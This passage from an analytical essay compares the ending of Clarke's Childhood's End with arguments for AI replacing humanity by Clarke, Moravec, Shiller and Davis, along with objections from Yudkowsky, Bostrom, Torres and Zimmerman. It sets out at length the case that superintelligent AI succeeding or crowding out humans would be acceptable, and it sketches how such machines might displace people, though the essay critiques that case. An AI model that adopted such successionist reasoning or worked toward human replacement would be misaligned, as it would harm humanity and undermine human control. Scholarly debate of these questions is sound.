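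In another version, the adults may choose whether the change goes ahead. This tests consent, which matters to readers who, like Walton, notice that everything in the book simply happens to humanity. If the adults agreed after learning the truth, the Overlords would have wronged them much less, but the merged mind would be no more human than it is in the novel. It is also unclear whether parents could rightly agree on behalf of a child who would lose their identity. Letting each person decide as an adult, and only for themselves, would avoid that problem.

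If the change took ten thousand years, roughly the time that separates people today from early farmers, the end state would be the same, but parents in every generation could still recognise their children. Readers who accept this version but hate Clarke's are probably grieving for the parents more than for humanity. Those who object to both care about the outcome itself. They could reasonably add that a slow change is safer, because people would have time to see where it was going and perhaps stop it.

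Finally, suppose the Overmind thinks, grows and crosses the galaxy exactly as in the novel, but feels nothing. This case isolates the question of whether anyone is there to benefit. Readers who were horrified by the ending would have one more reason to be, while those who found it happy would lose most of their reason, since a transformation can hardly fulfil the children if nobody is left to be fulfilled. Clarke gives the second group some reason to think the Overmind does have experience. Karellen describes it as conscious of intelligence everywhere, and Jan reports a sense of fulfilment as the children depart. But Karellen has only observed the Overmind from outside, and the fulfilment Jan reports may be his own rather than the Overmind's.

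## The novel and the case for AI successors

Clarke discussed machines replacing humanity in essays and interviews, but not in *Childhood's End*. He was much more cheerful about those machines than about the children who replace humanity in the novel.

### Clarke on machines as successors

Clarke's fullest statement of the idea is "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) reprints long extracts from the 1999 edition and notes where Clarke had changed the wording. The chapter begins with ape-men who picked up sticks and stones. Using tools favoured upright walking and skilful hands, which helped produce *Homo sapiens* and doomed the ape-men. Clarke writes that in this sense "tools invented man", and that this time "the tool we have invented is our successor."

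Clarke admits that the idea is old and mentions the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Clarke also criticizes flesh on engineering grounds. He argues that neurons are slow and bulky, the body spends most of its energy on rebuilding itself, and the eye is "a lousy camera". He considers flesh worst suited to space. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, the part where people can live unprotected would be about the size of an atom. Clarke expects humans to settle many other small regions, with enormous effort, but thinks that only machines can really conquer space.

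Clarke foresees a "brief Golden Age" in which people enjoy their new machine partners, and perhaps a time when humans and machines combine. He doubts that the combination can last, because the organic part would become a hindrance. Even then, he says, people would have "nothing to regret, and certainly nothing to fear". He argues that no individual lives for ever, so we shouldn't expect a species to. He also thinks that greater intelligence brings greater cooperativeness, so he finds the idea of hostile machines absurd. He offers no evidence for this link, and machines could do great harm without hostility if they didn't care about people.

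Clarke told BBC viewers much the same in 1964. In the passage O'Toole (2026) transcribes in *Quote Origin*, he predicts that machines will "completely outthink their makers" and calls it a privilege to be "stepping stones to higher things". Four decades later, in *Tomorrow's Explorers*, Clarke (2003) is more cautious and says only that our tools may make us extinct or irrelevant. He imagines "mechanical offspring" that pursue goals we cannot understand and leave for intergalactic space, while humans keep the Solar System.

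These writings share some ideas with the novel. In the Golden Age under the Overlords, art fades because conflict has ended. Clarke similarly writes in the 1962 chapter that intelligence needs struggle, so dullards may stay on "placid Earth" while genius flourishes elsewhere. He had publicly opposed Karellen's view that the stars are not for man, but he comes close to it in the chapter when he calls space "the realm of the machine, not of flesh and blood". He also mentions that intelligence might one day discard matter, as the Overmind has, but he leaves that thought to the mystics.

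The succession in the novel differs from the one in Clarke's essays, where people build their successors over generations and he sees little to grieve over. In the novel, a psychic change takes the children within days, and their parents grieve. Clarke also treated aliens and thinking machines as separate prospects. In an article about life in 2001, he wrote that either contact with intelligent aliens or the development of ultra-intelligent machines would make his forecasts worthless. The two are easy to confuse. An unsigned web page, You On AI's *Mechanical Evolution and Our Successors*, puts *Childhood's End* first on its reading list about machine successors, although the novel has none.

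### The argument for replacement

Successionists generally argue as follows:

1. What matters is mind, or good lives, and not membership of the human species.
2. AI could have more of what matters than humans do, or carry it further.
3. It would therefore be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity.

The conclusion needs something more, because AI might live splendidly alongside humans. A successionist also has to explain why the humans should go.

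Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described AI successors as humanity's children. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) names him and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as earlier proponents of desirable replacement. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988), excerpted on organism.earth, Moravec foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and compares present machines to newborns. He argues that people inherit both genes and culture, that culture is increasingly stored in libraries and computers, and that it can continue without our genes once machines can maintain and improve themselves. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said that robots would not mean our extinction any more than a new generation means the extinction of its parents.

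But when parents die, other humans remain, and after a complete replacement none would. Calling successors "children" also does not guarantee that they will carry on what came before them. The Greggsons' children, Jeffrey and Jennifer, have human genes but keep none of their parents' culture. Moravec's robots would have that culture without the genes, so they would be the better heirs if culture is what people most want to pass on, provided they cared about what they had inherited.

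The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes a more careful case for AI successors. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but without vices such as cruelty. He argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist.

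Shiller supports this principle with a view most people hold, that it is wrong to damage the climate for a small gain today. That choice also changes who will be born, so the people who suffer from it would not otherwise have existed and can hardly complain that it made them worse off. If the choice is still wrong, he reasons, it must be because it means picking a worse future over a better one. That gives us just as much reason to pick an excellent future over an acceptable one. He adds that if benefits could not outweigh harms, people could hardly justify any policy with large long-term effects, since almost all such policies do some harm.

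Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction because land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live better than we do. People would have artificial children, or fewer natural ones, and the last humans would live comfortably with their artificial offspring. He rules out force and suicide, and leaves open whether engineering our extinction is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

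He considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, including death. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that starting afresh would probably be easier and that human bodies would still need farmland. The third is that humans add variety to the world. He replies that artificial beings could add more, and he allows that a few small human communities could remain, a concession that nearly abandons the idea of human extinction.

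The argument depends heavily on what counts as a small loss. Shiller mainly considers the last generation's comfort. But many people want their families, languages or religions to outlast them, and if those wishes count, they would lose a great deal even if the end were comfortable. Shiller would call this a bias in favour of our own species, like one in favour of one's own race. Racial bias, however, wrongs people who already exist, and it is much less clear that never creating artificial beings wrongs them.

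Ginevra Lily Davis opens Arena's *The Silicon Man* with two posts by Elon Musk. In August 2014, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. In April 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared humans were just that. Teslo quotes a later remark in which he calls the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk now seems to see what worried him in 2014 as a kind of success, though he gives no argument for the change.

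Davis argues that if building superintelligence is the most important thing humans ever do, it could be our purpose in the same sense that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's curved beak, although nobody designed the beak. She recognizes that this isn't enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food, and he doubted that they would accept this as the meaning of life. Davis therefore asks for a purpose that is also grand, personal and good. Superintelligence would be grand, and she considers it personal because companies train AI on human writing, including stray tweets.

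She admits that goodness is the weakest part of her case. A superintelligence might destroy everything people value out of indifference, as builders destroy ant colonies. She replies that there is no reason to assume in advance that digital minds would have worse judgment than ours, and that today's morals would also have looked alien to past civilisations. But taking so large a risk would require some reason to think their judgment would be better, and there is no reason to assume that either.

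Successionism does not seem to be common, and Teslo says so herself. But she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place.

### Objections and replies

Émile Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) distinguishes three views of human extinction. Some people think it would be bad only because of how it came about, for example through violence. Others think the loss of everything that might have followed would also be bad. A third group would welcome extinction. A peaceful replacement might satisfy the first group, but the others will want to know what the successors would be like.

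Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, doubts that intelligent successors would preserve what matters by default. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one could leave the future almost worthless. For example, beings with every human value except a desire for novelty might find the best experience and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky doesn't want to freeze today's morals, but he thinks that improving them requires a standard for what counts as better, and that machines won't have ours unless someone builds it into them.

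This undermines Clarke's faith in cooperative machines. It also weakens Davis's comparison with moral progress, because people today approve of that progress by standards they partly inherited from the past. AI may inherit human standards from the writing it learns from, as Davis could reply, but a system can learn to predict what people value without valuing it. Shiller avoids the problem by assuming that the designers succeed, so his conclusion holds only if they do.

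The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). The successors might build a rich and intricate civilisation but have no experiences, which he likened to a Disneyland without children. Shiller replies that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, a creature built from them should act as we do, and we would be under pressure to think that it also feels. This reply applies less well to today's AI systems, which are not such close copies of brains. Shiller also finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had made artificial minds. He is right that this doubt leaves the moral question untouched, but anyone deciding whether to replace humanity would need an answer first, because nobody would be left to notice a mistake.

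Teslo objects to handover because people haven't consented to it, and that objection is even stronger against replacement. Shiller accepts that people may have a right to natural children, but if even a small minority keep having them, humanity survives. His plan would therefore work only if almost everyone agreed to it or were forced to comply, and he has ruled out force. A successionist might answer that no generation asks everyone's permission before it changes the future, and Davis points to the scientists who made the Industrial Revolution possible without foreseeing its results. But the people who lived with those results could at least try to change them, while a replacement would leave no people to do so.

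### Zimmerman's reading of the novel

Shiller never mentions *Childhood's End*, and the other writers on replacement appear to argue without it. SF Encyclopedia's *Transcendence* links the novel to the Singularity, the point at which intelligence passes beyond human understanding, but treats the book only as a classic story of what might come next. The most developed reading of the novel with AI in mind seems to be by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman (2026), in *What the Devil?*, published by the Society for UAP Studies, a group that studies unidentified anomalous phenomena.

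Zimmerman starts from the Overlords' devil-like appearance. The devil of the New Testament, he writes, works mainly by temptation, offering things that look good and hiding their consequences. The Overlords likewise offer peace and plenty while hiding that humanity will lose its future. He thinks this reminded readers in 1953 of Soviet communism, which promised abundance and sacrificed individuals to reach it. He sees the same pattern today in hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any mental task. In each case, living people become secondary to a higher goal, or even expendable.

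Zimmerman traces the pattern back to the Christian teaching that God became human so that humans might become divine. The German philosopher Hegel turned this into a history in which Spirit comes to know itself, and he called history a "slaughter-bench" because so many people die in the process. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected the cosmos to converge on a final unity in God, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up. Zimmerman says that most humans "have no say in this matter".

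Zimmerman judges such promises by a test from the writer Ken Wilber, who holds that genuine development goes beyond an earlier stage while keeping what was essential in it. He concludes that the Overmind fails because it dissolves people's separate points of view, and even the Earth is gone. He is less reliable on the novel's details. He says that the parents die a natural death, but many of them kill themselves. The Soviet comparison is also loose, because Soviet leaders announced the future they were building and the Overlords concealed theirs. In this respect, AI companies that talk openly about superintelligence are closer to the Soviet leaders than to Karellen.

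The test can also help sort proposals for AI successors. Moravec's robots would include human culture. Shiller's creatures would have good lives, but nothing specifically human might remain apart from his few small communities. Davis could say that her superintelligence includes a trace of everyone who posted online. Zimmerman doesn't settle how much inclusion is enough, but a trace of people in a machine that doesn't care about them seems too little.

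Zimmerman ends with a defence of human finitude, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this view, things matter to us because we are mortal, have bodies and live at a particular time in history, and modern technology encourages us to see everything, including ourselves, as a resource to optimise. Zimmerman worries that AGI could undermine meaning, responsibility and care as well as put people out of work. He doesn't reject technology, but he wants a "pedagogy of finitude" that would teach people to see their limits as a condition of a meaningful life. He also challenges a favourite text of AI enthusiasts, Nietzsche's description of man as a bridge to the Overman. Clarke closes "The Obsolescence of Man" with a version of this image, a rope across an abyss. Zimmerman prefers to see the Overman as a rare mortal who would gladly live the same life over and over, and so would have little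 reason to escape the body.

This helps explain what could be missing from a life without struggle or death. But if limits give life meaning, machines could have them too. Shiller suggests that artificial creatures could be mortal, fail at things and be unlucky in love. Zimmerman could answer that meaning requires a human body and a human history, but then he would be defending humanity in particular rather than finitude. He also gives little guidance about which limits people should keep, and few people think that life lost meaning when medicine eradicated smallpox.

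### How AI differs from the Overmind

Zimmerman's comparison also depends on how closely AI resembles the events of the novel. One large difference is that people could build AI more slowly, build a different kind or not build it, whereas neither the Overlords nor the parents can stop the change in the children. Musk's bootloader and Davis's story of evolution working towards digital minds make AI seem as inevitable as the ending of the novel. Competition between companies and countries does make stopping difficult, but that is a problem of getting people to agree, and no agreement could have stopped the change in the Greggsons' children.

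AI is also not born of human parents, and no child has to turn into an AI for AI to exist. In the novel, the Overmind takes Jennifer and the rest of the next generation. These children are the successors, so their arrival is also the end of humanity. Humans could go on having children after building superintelligence, unless it killed them, crowded them out or persuaded them to stop. Unlike the parents in the novel, the builders of AI can also try to give their successors human values, though they may fail.

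Another difference is that Clarke makes the Overmind a mind, while it is an open question whether an AI successor would experience anything. Someone could accept the end of *Childhood's End* because a great mind lives on, and still reject replacement by AI because the AI might have no experiences.

Finally, AI could lead to many outcomes besides the novel's single ending. Davis mentions a sudden Singularity, a slow spread of data centres that crowds out living things, and a merger of humans with machines. In Clarke's 2003 version, the machines leave and humans stay. Clarke's engineering argument also gives some support to coexistence. If machines do best in the parts of the universe where flesh cannot live, they have less need of the small part where it can, which weakens Shiller's case for clearing humans away. The danger is greatest early on, because the machines would start on Earth and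 would need its energy and materials before they could reach any elsewhere.
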